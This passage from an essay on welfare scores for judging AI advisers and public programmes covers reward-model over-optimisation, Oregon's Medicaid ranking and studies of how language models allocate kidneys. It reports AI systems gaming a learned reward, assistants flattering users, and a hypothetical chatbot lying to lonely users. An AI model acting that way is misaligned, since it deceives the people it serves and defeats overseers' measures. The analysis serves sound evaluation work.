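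gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where α is how fast the score rises at first and β is how quickly the gains run out. The gold score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers, and the gold score is 1. Picking the best of about 22,000 answers gives d = 3 and a gold score of only 0.75. The small reward model's own score would keep rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would never know when to stop.

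Reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model itself, produced a similar rise and fall, with a slightly different formula:

gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Errors that follow a bell curve can't explain the fall. In the earlier example of choosing among 1,000 programmes, such errors made the winner's score misleading, but searching through more programmes still led to better choices. Here, too much searching led to worse answers, so the small reward models must have had other faults, such as rare but very large errors.

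Larger reward models and more data delayed the fall, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. Every label in these experiments was correct, because the preferred answer was always the one with the higher gold-model score. A developer training a reward model on people's life satisfaction three weeks later would have labels that are right barely more than half the time, and would need far more of them.

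The experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now very old, and their gold standard was another model, so developers can't use the curves to find the peak for a current adviser. But Lambert, in a September 2026 book, calls over-optimisation unavoidable in this kind of training, because a learned reward only approximates what people want. He lists several ways to limit it, such as averaging several reward models. The most common is to penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the 2022 experiments, however, this penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't raise the best gold score that training could reach.

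A developer can look for the point where more training stops helping by keeping a second scorer out of training. Lambert describes an experiment in which researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. For an AI adviser, a follow-up survey would be a better second scorer. If users' predicted wellbeing rises from one version to the next but their surveyed wellbeing doesn't, further training is probably exploiting the predictor's errors.

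### A mode trained for long-term wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues propose that AI companies offer at least one widely available, optional mode trained and evaluated for long-term wellbeing instead of immediate approval. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it.

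One example is someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest who rarely replies. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, and people would approve of it each time. But repeating it every few days for two months helps the person avoid the truth. A training method that scores each reply separately can't detect this, because no single reply is bad.

One proposal describes three training signals, each needing more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's view or offering comfort without endorsing what the user did. The second uses a model trained to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by their later results, such as whether people regretted a decision.

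The evidence above suggests a weakness in each signal. A model rewarded for inviting users to consider another view could learn to end every reply with "How might she see it?", whether or not the question helps. The predictor is a reward model, so too much training against it would eventually make the advice worse. Comparisons of later results are noisy because many other things affect people's lives, although regret about a particular decision should be less noisy than life satisfaction because it depends on fewer of them.

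The proposal is an argument, and nobody has yet shown that training a model this way leaves people better off. Anderson and colleagues answer four objections to the proposal.

One objection is that people like the present assistants, and that a model trained for their long-term good would be preachy. The proposal would keep the ordinary mode alongside the coaching mode, which answers the complaint but limits how much good the proposal can do. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred and trusted the AI that flattered them, so those who would gain most from a coach may be the least likely to choose one. Letting users choose also makes the coaching mode harder to evaluate, because those who choose to be challenged may already be ready to change. To measure its effect, a company would have to offer it to a random selection of users and compare everyone who was offered it, including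 those who turned it down, with everyone who wasn't.

Others think that companies could fix the problem by changing the product, with warnings or a choice of tone, without changing the training. Anderson and colleagues reply that such changes would constantly conflict with what the model had learned to do. Some evidence supports their view. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, neither a label saying that the reply came from AI nor a change of tone reduced the effects of flattery. In the British trial, instructions that stressed safety had no detectable effect on wellbeing or on how often the model produced harmful advice, but harmful advice was so rare that there was little to reduce. Better instructions might still work, and a company should test them first because they cost much less than retraining.

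Another objection is that measuring long-term outcomes is too difficult and too intrusive. Anderson and colleagues agree that it is difficult, and want companies to collect as little data as possible, and only from volunteers. They add that companies already train on engagement, which also affects people's lives without anyone checking how. That is a good reason to measure outcomes, but it doesn't make the measurements accurate. About 12,600 volunteers are enough to compare two versions of an adviser, and a company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users could easily recruit that many. Grading individual answers this way isn't feasible. Companies could therefore train on signals that are easier to collect, and use surveys to decide whether the new version is better. They would still have to follow up with people who didn't respond, since unhappy users may be the first to stop answering.

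The hardest objection to answer is that somebody has to decide what wellbeing is. Anderson and colleagues define it broadly, as how far a conversation supports a person's functioning and life over time, and say they don't want to impose a single moral doctrine. They rely on user choice and openness about what the company is training for, and admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. But training has to reward something definite. If carers usually become less satisfied, a model rewarded for users' later life satisfaction would tend to discourage someone from giving up a job they love to look after a sick parent. A model rewarded for low regret might encourage them to do it.

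Scoring advice against users' stated goals would avoid choosing their goals for them. If someone says that caring for their father matters more to them than being happy this year, the adviser would score well by helping them care for him. But the company could no longer add up the scores to see which version of the adviser does more good, because progress in caring for a sick father and progress in training for a marathon have no common unit. It would also have to decide what the adviser should do when a user's goal is to win an argument with their sister.

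## What the best-scoring answer can leave out

In 1990 Oregon tried to use scores to decide which treatments its poorest residents would get. It wanted to extend Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to about 118,000 more people and pay for it by covering fewer services. A commission of 11 volunteers, five of them doctors, had to rank services by importance. The legislature would then fund the list from the top until the money ran out.

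According to the Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991), the commission began by surveying residents by telephone about how bad various symptoms and limitations would be, asking doctors how patients fared with and without each treatment, and comparing the benefit with the cost. This was close to ranking treatments by cost per QALY.

Baron and Ubel (2001), in *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, report that the commission's list ranked surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy about the same as caps for damaged teeth. In an ectopic pregnancy, the embryo grows outside the womb, which can kill the mother. According to The American Prospect's *Unhealthy Rations* (1991), the list also ranked treatments for thumb-sucking and acute headaches much higher than treatment for cystic fibrosis. The commission never sent this list to the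 legislature.

Correct arithmetic can produce such a ranking. Suppose a dental cap costs $40 and improves someone's quality of life by 0.1 for four years, while an emergency operation costs $4,000 and gives a dying patient 40 more years in full health. The cap gains 0.4 QALYs and the operation gains 40, so both cost $100 per QALY and rank equally. The state could fit 100 caps for the price of one operation, and either purchase would gain 40 QALYs.

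### Bad data or a duty to rescue

Some of the trouble came from the data. The commission gave up on a full review of medical research because few studies were conclusive, and relied mainly on doctors' estimates. According to *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter to a medical journal, the physician David Eddy blamed errors in the costs, vague definitions of health states, the misuse of one method, and the omission of values such as rescue.

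*Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared the order of services on Oregon's lists with published cost-effectiveness estimates, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The 1990 list was meant to rank services by cost-effectiveness, but its correlation with the published estimates was −0.08, so the two were almost unrelated. Oregon's next three lists, which no longer relied on cost-effectiveness alone, matched the estimates better, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.39. The published estimates have errors too, but they would have to be nearly worthless for a good ranking to have a correlation of −0.08 with them.

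People also exaggerate minor problems when they rate them on a scale. Baron and Ubel cite a study that asked people to rate life with a harmless, pea-sized cyst on the hand from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (perfect health). The average answer was 92. Taken literally, this means curing 13 such cysts does more good than saving a life. A list built from ratings like these will put small complaints too high.

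David Hadorn, a doctor who had advised the commission, argued that better data would not have fixed the list, because it clashed with the duty to rescue. Many people feel obliged to save someone from death when they can, even if the money would do more good elsewhere. Under this duty, someone who will die of appendicitis without an operation has a stronger claim than people with damaged teeth, however many of them there are.

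Baron and Ubel tested whether people still object to a cost-effectiveness ranking when they can't blame the data behind it. They asked 70 people recruited online to rate 16 treatments, such as removing warts, by how much good each did for its cost. They then showed each person a priority list built from that person's own answers. Of the 70, 47 wanted to change the list, and they tended to move up treatments that cost more and did more for each patient. In a later experiment, the researchers calculated the ranking from ratings of benefit and a list of costs. This tendency was much stronger, and it didn't weaken when each line began with the number of patients the same money could treat.

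Their explanation is that people who look at a finished list pay attention to its most prominent feature, the benefit to each patient, and neglect the cost. They describe an earlier study of two road safety programmes, one saving 100 lives for $55 million and the other 30 lives for $12 million. Most people chose the larger programme, although it costs $550,000 per life saved and the smaller one costs $400,000. But when similar people were asked how many lives the larger programme would need to save to be equally attractive, they usually gave a number above 100, which implies that the smaller one was better.

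Baron and Ubel conclude that someone who dislikes a ranking should repeat the procedure more carefully instead of moving items by intuition. A believer in the duty to rescue could answer that the ratings left out that duty, and that people only noticed the omission when they saw a dying patient ranked level with a toothache. Both explanations predict much the same revisions, so the experiments can't distinguish between them, and Baron and Ubel allow that the duty to rescue may also play a part.

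So nobody can say how much of Oregon's failure was due to bad data. Bad data probably explains the strangest placements, since the list resembled the published research so little. But even with perfect data, there would still have been cases like the 100 caps and the operation, where the sums are right and many people reject the answer.

The commission responded by sorting services into ranked categories, with treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery at the top. It ordered services by benefit within each category and then moved some by hand. The federal government still rejected the plan in 1992 because of the disability objection. The argument continues. *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, a letter to Oregon legislators, thanks them for voting in committee to stop the state from using QALYs to rank services.

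### Options that score alike

An evaluator can look for other omissions by constructing two options with the same score and asking whether it matters which one people get.

Suppose a health service can either keep a clinic open later, which would give 100 people one QALY each, or move the clinic across the city, which would give 200 people there one QALY each and take one from each of the 100 people it now serves. Both plans have a net gain of 100 QALYs, but only the second gives anyone grounds to complain that the service made them worse off. Income weights and the severity modifier change how much each gain or loss counts, but one person's gain can still cancel another's loss.

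Welfare scores can also leave out consent. Suppose a care company wants to reduce depression among its 200 residents, all of whom can make their own decisions. It can offer them therapy or mix an antidepressant into their meals without telling them. If each resident gains half a QALY under either plan, at the same cost, the plans tie in QALYs. They could also tie in life satisfaction if the residents never find out about the drug.

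A life satisfaction score can leave out whether an adviser lied. Two chatbots could each raise lonely users' life satisfaction by 0.3 points, one by persuading them to join a choir and the other by falsely telling them that old friends have been asking after them. Flattery is a milder form of this deception. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, describe the usual philosophical disagreement. A strict deontologist, who judges acts by moral rules, would refuse to lie even if the truth did harm, while a utilitarian would lie if it prevented harm and increased happiness overall. Many utilitarians would add that people stop trusting advisers who lie, but this loss of trust is hard to detect in a survey of users who haven't discovered the lie.

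A developer might ask another language model to judge such cases. Nokhiz and colleagues gave three fairly small open models varied versions of the same moral problem and asked them to reason from one moral theory at a time. In the worst setting, the answers in 78% of pairs contradicted each other. Each scenario produced only three pairs to compare, so the percentage is rough, and larger models may do better. Checking whether the old friends really did ask would catch this chatbot, and it is easier than settling the moral question.

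The scores also don't measure whether a procedure is fair. Suppose 200 patients need a treatment and there are only 100 places. The clinic's director could draw lots or give the places to people she knows. If every patient would gain the same amount, the total score is the same either way.

The scores also depend on who gets counted. A hospital may be able to buy eggs at the same price from a farm that cages its hens or one that keeps them in a field. The choice affects the hens but not the patients' health, their satisfaction or GDP. Britain's life satisfaction survey leaves out prisoners and care home residents, though statisticians could interview them. Nobody can interview hens or people who will be born in 2150, so somebody else has to judge how they fare.

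The pair researchers have studied most concerns responsibility. Two people need a kidney and only one is available. Each would gain ten QALYs from it, but one damaged their kidneys by drinking heavily for years.

### Content with very little

Two women each rate their lives at 6 out of 10. One can work, own land and leave her husband. The other can do none of these things and stopped thinking about them long ago. Sen objects to satisfaction scores because a score like the second woman's is partly a product of her situation. People who can't change their circumstances often make life bearable by giving up hopes that would only hurt them.

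Sen supported the argument with a survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but fewer than 3% of the widows did. Widows in that society were generally worse fed and worse cared for than widowers, so the most likely explanation is that they had come to think of poor health as normal.

The same thing can affect QALYs, because patients describe their own health on the EQ-5D. Someone who has always had back pain may answer that she has no pain, and a treatment that cures it would then gain no QALYs.

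Sen's alternative is the capability approach, which focuses on what people are actually able to do and be. He uses "functionings" for what a person does or is, such as being well nourished, and "capabilities" for the functionings that are really open to them. Someone who is fasting may be as undernourished as someone who is starving, but could choose to eat. Income is a poor guide to capabilities because people need different amounts to do the same things. A wheelchair user with an average income may still be unable to get to work if the buses have no ramps.

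Anyone who wants to score capabilities must first choose which ones count. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed ten, including bodily health, affiliation and control over one's environment, and argued that governments should bring everyone up to a threshold on each. Sen declined to fix a list and wanted each society to choose its own through public discussion. Health economists built the ICECAP-A, a questionnaire that measures how much stability, attachment, independence, achievement and enjoyment adults say they are able to have. Its scores run from 0 (no capability) to 1 (full capability).

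This brings back some of the old problems. A value set turns the answers into a score, so someone's preferences determine how much independence matters compared with enjoyment. And the woman who has stopped thinking about leaving home may report that she is quite independent. Evaluators can guard against this better by using facts that don't depend on her outlook, such as whether the law lets her own land. Critics may also object that the approach has outsiders telling a contented person that her life is worse than she thinks. Sen's defenders can reply that giving her the right to own land doesn't require her to use it.

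### When people choose less than the maximum

These omissions matter because many people care about more than the total benefit. In 1996 Ubel and three colleagues asked prospective jurors, medical ethicists and experts in medical decision making to choose between two cancer screening tests on a fixed budget. The cheaper test could reach everybody and prevent 1,000 deaths, while the more effective one could reach only half the population and prevent 1,100. A majority of the jurors and of the ethicists, and 41% of the decision experts, chose to test everybody, accepting 100 extra deaths in exchange for equal access.

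The best-scoring answer can also leave out the priority some people give to the dying. Baron and Ubel describe someone who places a condition halfway between death and normal health, which gives it a weight of 0.5. By that weight, curing 100 people of the condition should do as much good as saving 50 lives, but the same person might still prefer saving 25 lives to curing the 100.

Neither result proves that people are right. The jurors may have treated equal access as a rule for choosing between equally good options and not noticed that it would save fewer lives here. But the minority of experts who also chose equal access are hard to dismiss as careless, since they knew what a maximiser would choose.

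This complication doesn't arise in the kidney case, because both patients benefit equally. In an earlier study, which researchers have since used to test language models, about 68% of people gave the kidney to the patient with no history of harmful behaviour, about 29% preferred to decide at random, and 3% chose the other patient. The QALY total is the same for all three choices, so it provides no basis for preferring one.

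### What language models do with the kidney

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, put this case to 12 language models, running seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 versions. The models first rated how responsible patients were for behaviour such as smoking or heavy drinking. They averaged 4.43 out of 5, and people averaged 4.42.

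The models and the people then disagreed about who should get the kidney. Versions that reasoned at length gave it to the less culpable patient 9.4% of the time, compared with 24.7% for the others. Most versions chose at random in nearly every trial. The models also rated deciding by behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Models that had rated the patient as highly responsible usually acknowledged this in their written reasoning, then set it aside to treat the patients equally.

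Hosseini and colleagues think this is a stable commitment to fair procedure and more than a side effect of training models to avoid answers that look discriminatory. Part of their evidence is that the models rate the alternative as unfair. This is weak support, because such training could easily produce both the rating and the random choice. The researchers don't claim that most people are right, and their comparison group was mostly Western and educated.

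The models' choices also depended more than people's on whether the patient could have known the risks. Versions without extended reasoning chose the less culpable patient 37.4% of the time when the other patient had known that the behaviour was dangerous, and 12.6% when the other patient had no access to that information. People's answers barely changed. Many readers will prefer the models' answers here.

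Models don't always choose at random. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants, and models rarely used the option of tossing a coin. On average, 17% of people went against the majority's choice in a given case, compared with between 0.2% and 6% of the models' answers. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that models choose at random when two patients are identical except for something the models don't take into account, because they then have no other basis for choosing.

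In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 208 invented cases about rare diseases, each with two defensible options that served different values. All the models chose justice more often than any other value, in 57% to 70% of the cases where it was at stake. Among the justice options, they mostly chose those that Zhao and colleagues label equality. The researchers conclude that models put equal shares of resources ahead of patients' needs.

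But Zhao and colleagues define equality by whether a very expensive therapy, costing perhaps $2 million a year, is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of a limited budget. A model that refuses such a therapy may be protecting equal shares, or it may be considering the good the money would do for other patients, as a health economist would. The models could answer only "A" or "B", so their choices don't show which. GPT-4.1, one of the 11 models tested, also drafted the cases, and nearly all of those involving justice had a committee make the decision. In the GPT models, the odds of choosing the patient's autonomy were 5.7 times higher when an individual made the decision than when a committee did. An AI adviser might therefore give the budget managers and one of their patients different advice about the same medicine.

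Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, found more variety. They gave 12 models and 25 American doctors 50 clinical dilemmas and estimated how much weight each gave to four values. The models differed from one another, and most fell within the range of the doctors. But in 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the doctors chose the same option, whereas a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. A patient who asks one model several times therefore probably won't hear the disagreement they may hear from several doctors.

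### What training on QALYs would change

None of these studies trained a model to maximise QALYs, but we can calculate which choices that reward would favour. In the kidney case, the reward is ten whichever patient the model picks, and the same if it tosses a coin. Training on that case would therefore leave the model's behaviour roughly unchanged.

Now suppose the patient who drank would gain nine QALYs and the other ten. Tossing a coin scores 9.5 on average, and always choosing the patient who didn't drink scores ten. With enough training, the model would stop tossing coins and choose that patient every time. It would then agree with most people, but for a different reason. If the drinker were younger and stood to gain 12 QALYs, the model would always choose the drinker. It would also learn to ignore whether the patient had known the risks, because that doesn't affect anyone's health.

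So the training would remove lotteries except in exact ties, and models that now tend to avoid judging would always favor the better prognosis. In the rare disease cases, a reward that counted only the QALYs of the patient in the case would train models to approve the $2 million therapy. If the reward also subtracted the QALYs the money could buy elsewhere, it would train them to refuse the therapy, which they already tend to do.

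Dickerson and colleagues show that such habits are fairly easy to change. After fine-tuning on a small number of human decisions, the models' answers moved closer to people's and expressed indecision more often, though their uncertainty still did not match people's. Training on human decisions would fix different omissions than training on QALYs would, but it would also teach an adviser to score patients lower for drinking, which almost a third of the people in the kidney study did not want.

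### Can every omission become a weight?

One response to all these omissions is to include them in the score. The legal scholar Matthew Adler has developed this approach through social welfare functions that give priority to the worse off. For example, an analyst could rate each person's wellbeing from 0 to 100 and add up the square roots of the ratings. Raising someone from 4 to 9 then counts as much as raising someone else from 49 to 64, since each adds 1 to the total.

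Health economists do something similar in distributional cost-effectiveness analysis, which estimates who gains QALYs from a programme and who loses them because the money is no longer available for other care. Suppose a screening programme gains 70 QALYs for the better-off half of the population and 30 for the worse-off half. The spending it replaces would have gained 30 for the better-off half and 50 for the worse-off half. The better-off half therefore gains 40 and the worse-off half loses 20. The total rises by 20, so the programme passes an ordinary analysis. If a QALY for the worse-off half counts double, the net gain is zero, and with any larger weight the programme fails. This method directly addresses the case of the clinic that moves across the city.

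Fleurbaey argues, in discussing dashboards, that a formula can represent any consistent set of choices. If he is right, defenders of weights can say that an omission is a fault in a particular score, not a reason to reject scoring. But Adler's functions rank outcomes by people's wellbeing, so they would have to be extended to other kinds of facts to include consent or desert.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson rejects that extension. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) she argues that we value things in different ways, and that weighing amounts suits only some of them. Respecting someone's refusal means letting it settle the matter. An official who records it as a loss of half a QALY and carries on hasn't respected it, even in part. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) holds that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject.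 Objections come from individuals, one at a time, so small benefits to many people don't add up to one large reason. In his best-known example, a technician is trapped in a television station, getting painful electric shocks, and freeing him requires interrupting a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks we should free him however many people are watching. He would presumably say the same about appendicitis and dental caps. Hosseini and colleagues compare the models' refusal to judge patients to his view.

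The care home example tests both positions. Therapy given with consent and an antidepressant given in secret each gain the 200 residents a total of 100 QALYs. Suppose an analyst subtracts half a QALY for each resident medicated in secret. The drug's total falls to zero and therapy wins, as it should. But if a better drug gained 1.2 QALYs per resident, its total after the penalty would be 0.7 × 200 = 140, and the score would favour secret medication. A larger penalty only raises the gain a drug needs to win.

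The penalty also leads to odd conclusions about preventing violations. Suppose a manager could expose a rival home that secretly medicates five people, but only by secretly medicating one of her own residents. Five penalties outweigh one, so medicating him gets the better score. Most people who believe that her resident has a right to refuse would say that the right rules out medicating him even to prevent more violations elsewhere.

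A defender of weights can fix both faults by making the penalty unlimited and counting only violations by the person deciding. The penalty must also disappear whenever the resident agrees, since only he can waive the right. With these changes, the weight works exactly like a rule against medicating competent people without consent. Writing the rule as a number does no harm, but an evaluator has to know the rule before choosing the number, so the score can't be used to check the rule.

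People often reason about moral choices in ways that a simple weighted sum would miss. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 Americans about who should get a kidney. Half of them used cut-offs or otherwise counted a fact about a patient unevenly. Four changed their minds during the interview, so rules based on people's first answers may be no more reliable than weights.

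Anderson's and Scanlon's views are harder to apply when the harms are small risks spread over many people. Suppose an infection breaks out in the care home, and keeping the 200 residents indoors for two weeks would remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for each of 5,000 people in the town. The residents have the stronger objection if we compare one resident's two lost weeks with one neighbour's tiny risk, but the neighbours do if we compare those weeks with the death that somebody may suffer. Scanlon's followers disagree about which comparison is correct.

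The WELLBY calculation favors closing the doors. Confining 200 people for two weeks adds up to 7.7 person-years, so if confinement lowers their life satisfaction by two points, the loss is about 15 WELLBYs. The outbreak would be expected to cause half a death. If a victim would otherwise have lived ten more years at a satisfaction of 6, and the neutral point is 1, preventing half a death saves 25 WELLBYs. A manager could reasonably accept this calculation as a reason to close the doors for two weeks and still refuse to do any such calculation about the meals.

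## A worked case: three programmes, three scores and one decision

The care home manager could weigh two weeks indoors against a small risk of death because WELLBYs measure both. Public bodies often have to choose between programmes so different that each score covers only part of the choice. Suppose a regional authority has £6 million and three proposals, each costing the full amount. All the figures are invented.

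- Programme A is a medicine. It would let 200 patients live 1.5 years longer, at a health weight of 0.7 and a life satisfaction of 6.
- Programme B is a therapy service. For one year it would raise the health weights of 4,000 people by 0.04 and their life satisfaction by 0.4 points. It would also help 80 of them return to work, where each would produce £30,000 of output.
- Programme C is job training. It would add £15 million to output and raise the life satisfaction of 2,000 people by 0.1 points for two years.

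Programme A produces 200 × 1.5 × 0.7 = 210 QALYs and B produces 4,000 × 0.04 = 160. In WELLBYs, A produces 200 × 1.5 × 6 = 1,800, B produces 4,000 × 0.4 = 1,600, and C produces 2,000 × 0.1 × 2 = 400. Almost all the benefits arrive within two years, so the table leaves out discounting.

| | A: medicine | B: therapy | C: training |
|---|---|---|---|
| QALYs gained | 210 | 160 | 0 |
| Cost per QALY | £28,571 | £37,500 | none gained |
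| Passes at £35,000 per QALY? | Yes | No | No |
| WELLBYs gained | 1,800 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Cost per WELLBY | £3,333 | £3,750 | £15,000 |
| Passes at £13,000 per WELLBY? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Added output | £0 | £2.4 million | £15 million |
| Output exceeds the £6 million cost? | No | No | Yes |

Only A passes the QALY test, A and B pass the WELLBY test, and only C passes the output test. B comes second on all three scores, so anyone who funds the top programme on a single score will never choose B.

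Adding the scores together doesn't solve the problem, because they partly measure the same benefits. Someone who recovers from depression reports better health, rates their life higher and may go back to work, which can raise all three scores. If an analyst valued B's QALYs at the government's £70,158 each and its WELLBYs at £13,000 each, then added the output, the total would be £34.4 million, with much of the benefit counted two or three times. HM Treasury tells analysts to explain clearly how they avoid this. The simplest way is to keep the scores in separate rows.

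The authority should also check whether C's evaluators asked about health. People who find better work may become healthier, so if the evaluators never asked, C's entry should be "not measured" rather than 0.

### How little it takes to change the results

A gains 1,800 WELLBYs only if the neutral point is 0. At a neutral point of 1, which British officials preferred, A gains 1,500 and B ranks first. At 2, A gains 1,200. At 5, it gains 300, fewer than C, and no longer passes at £20,000 per WELLBY. The totals for B and C stay the same because neither programme changes how long anyone lives.

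Surveys don't settle where the neutral point is. *Linear WELLBYs for Comparing Interventions* (2026), a briefing from The Unjournal, which arranges public reviews of research, reproduces a table of estimates compiled by a researcher at the Happier Lives Institute. The briefing includes a warning that AI helped to write it, so its figures need checking against the original studies. When 70 people in Ghana and Kenya were asked at what point life becomes worse than dying, the answer was 0.56. When 101 people, probably in Britain, were asked for the lowest satisfaction at which they would accept living an extra year, it was 6.05. The largest survey, of 1,800 people in Brazil, China and Britain, put the neutral point at about 2.4 or 2.5.

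With a neutral point of 0.56, A gains 1,632 WELLBYs and just beats B. With a neutral point of 2.4, it gains 1,080. At 6.05 its total is slightly negative, so a medicine that keeps people alive counts as harming them. Few of us would say that about people who rate their lives at 6 out of 10, which is a good reason to doubt that the question that produced the 6.05 figure measures the neutral point at all.

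The QALY result is just as sensitive. If therapy raised health weights by 0.05 instead of 0.04, B would gain 200 QALYs at £30,000 each and meet the threshold. Suppose the 0.04 estimate came from a trial with 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.25 in individual health weights. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.06, which corresponds to a cost per QALY of £83,000 down to £24,000, so even a fairly large trial can't show which side of the threshold B is on.

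The authority would also need to know which value set produced the 0.04. If it was the old one, and B's QALY gain fell by 37% under the new one, the median fall for medicines that only improve quality of life, its cost per QALY would rise to about £59,500. The fall might be smaller, because anxiety and depression count for relatively more in the new value set.

The UK government tells officials to calculate switching values, the values an assumption would have to reach before an option stopped being worth the money. The same method can show when a ranking would change. In the table, one assumption changes at a time.

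| Assumption | Value used | Switching value | What happens there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral point | 0 | 0.67 | B overtakes A in WELLBYs |
| Neutral point | 0 | 4.46 | A fails at £13,000 per WELLBY |
| A's added life | 1.5 years | 1.22 years | A fails at £35,000 per QALY |
| B's gain in health weight | 0.04 | 0.043 | B passes at £35,000 per QALY |
| Value of a WELLBY | £13,000 | £15,000 | C passes |
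| Share of C's output that is really extra | 100% | 40% | C's output no longer exceeds its cost |

A pass or a fail means less when the switching value is close to the value used. B fails on QALYs by 0.003 of a health weight, a difference no trial could detect. C may fail on WELLBYs only because the Treasury's £13,000 is in 2019 prices. British prices have risen by more than 15% since then, so C would pass if the analyst updated the figure.

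### A procedure

The case suggests seven steps for anyone using a welfare score to check advice.

1. Ask whether the score fits the question.
2. Compute more than one score.
3. Vary the built-in value judgments.
4. List what the scores leave out.
5. Ask who gains from a high number.
6. Keep one measure that earns nobody a reward.
7. Decide, and record the reasons.

The two tables above cover the second and third steps.

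Whether a score fits depends on what the money is for. *The Green Book* says that an option that doesn't meet a proposal's objectives can't be value for money, and tells officials to drop it before detailed scoring. If the £6 million came from a medicines budget, cost per QALY would be the natural score. If it came from a fund for economic growth, the authority would care most about output, but it should still be suspicious of the £15 million. British officials may name growth as an objective, but the guide tells them not to compare options by their effect on GDP, because most proposals are too small to change it noticeably. They must also assume that everyone who takes a new job leaves another one, unless their chief economist has signed off compelling evidence that more people will work. On that assumption, B's £2.4 million can't be counted, and C can count only what trainees produce beyond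 what they would have produced anyway.

Suppose the fund's written purpose is to improve residents' health and wellbeing. QALYs and WELLBYs then both measure what the fund is meant to improve, and extra output matters only if it makes people's lives better. C produces a quarter as many WELLBYs as B, so the choice is mainly between A and B.

*The Green Book* also requires officials to keep "business as usual" on the shortlist. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite an estimate that existing health services produce a QALY for about £13,000. At that rate, £6 million spent on those services would buy about 460 QALYs, more than twice what A gains. An authority that could give the money to its local clinics would have to take that option seriously, but suppose here that the terms of the grant forbid it.

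The list of what the scores leave out should be short enough to use. Each of A's patients gains 1.05 QALYs and each of B's gains 0.04, which matters to anyone who feels a duty to rescue people from death. A's patients would have more time with their families, and B's patients may have children who would benefit from a parent's recovery. Either programme might mostly reach people in the richer districts. HM Treasury wants analysts to at least record the effects they can't price, and the summary table recommended in *The Green Book* has places for these effects, for risks and for who gains. The authority should ask whether each item could reverse the choice, and keep the description short if it couldn't, so that the items that could are easy to see.

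All three proposals come from people who gain if the authority believes them. The medicine's manufacturer probably supplied the figure of 1.5 years. If its estimate of the cost per QALY were too low by the average gap that Xie and Zhou found for industry-funded studies, the true figure would be about £42,600. A therapy provider that surveys its own patients, or a training company that estimates its own trainees' output, has a similar motive. *The Green Book* asks officials to correct every appraisal for optimism by raising costs and lowering benefits. If the authority cut all the benefits by 20%, A would cost about £35,700 per QALY and no option would pass on cost per QALY.

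### A measure that earns nobody a reward

If the authority funds B and pays the provider according to how much its patients' life satisfaction rises, the provider has a reason to lose touch with patients who are doing badly. The authority can protect itself by choosing, before the therapy starts, a second measure that doesn't affect anyone's pay. It could use how often patients see their doctor about depression, which surgeries already record for their own purposes.

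The authority should write down in advance what it expects. Suppose earlier research suggests that when satisfaction rises by 0.4 points, visits fall from four a year to three. Someone outside the provider then counts the visits of everyone who started therapy, including those who dropped out, and compares them with those of similar people on a waiting list. If the provider reports a gain of 0.4 points and visits have fallen by about one a year, the two measures support each other. If visits haven't changed, the authority should investigate.

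It shouldn't assume that the provider has cheated. Patients who feel better might still see their doctor regularly, and some therapists encourage people to ask for help. The second measure is also a proxy, but it is useful because the provider had no reason to distort it, so an error in one measure is less likely to appear in the other.

This protection weakens as soon as the measure has consequences. If the provider learns that an investigation could end its contract, it has an incentive to discourage patients from seeing their doctor, which could harm them. The authority can limit the damage by choosing at random among several measures each year, or by using a mismatch only as a reason to survey patients again independently. It can't remove the problem altogether, because a measure that could never change a decision wouldn't be worth collecting.

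The authority could check A against death registrations, which the manufacturer can't influence and which would show whether patients live 1.5 years longer than similar patients did before. It could check C against trainees' earnings in tax records. It could also reserve one welfare score for checking, for instance by paying B's provider according to health gains and asking about life satisfaction only to check those gains.

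### How NICE committees use a range

NICE's committees regularly make decisions about medicines like A, and the threshold alone doesn't determine whether they approve one. According to NICE's manual, the committees have no precise maximum cost per QALY, because nobody knows the costs and benefits of everything else the money could buy.

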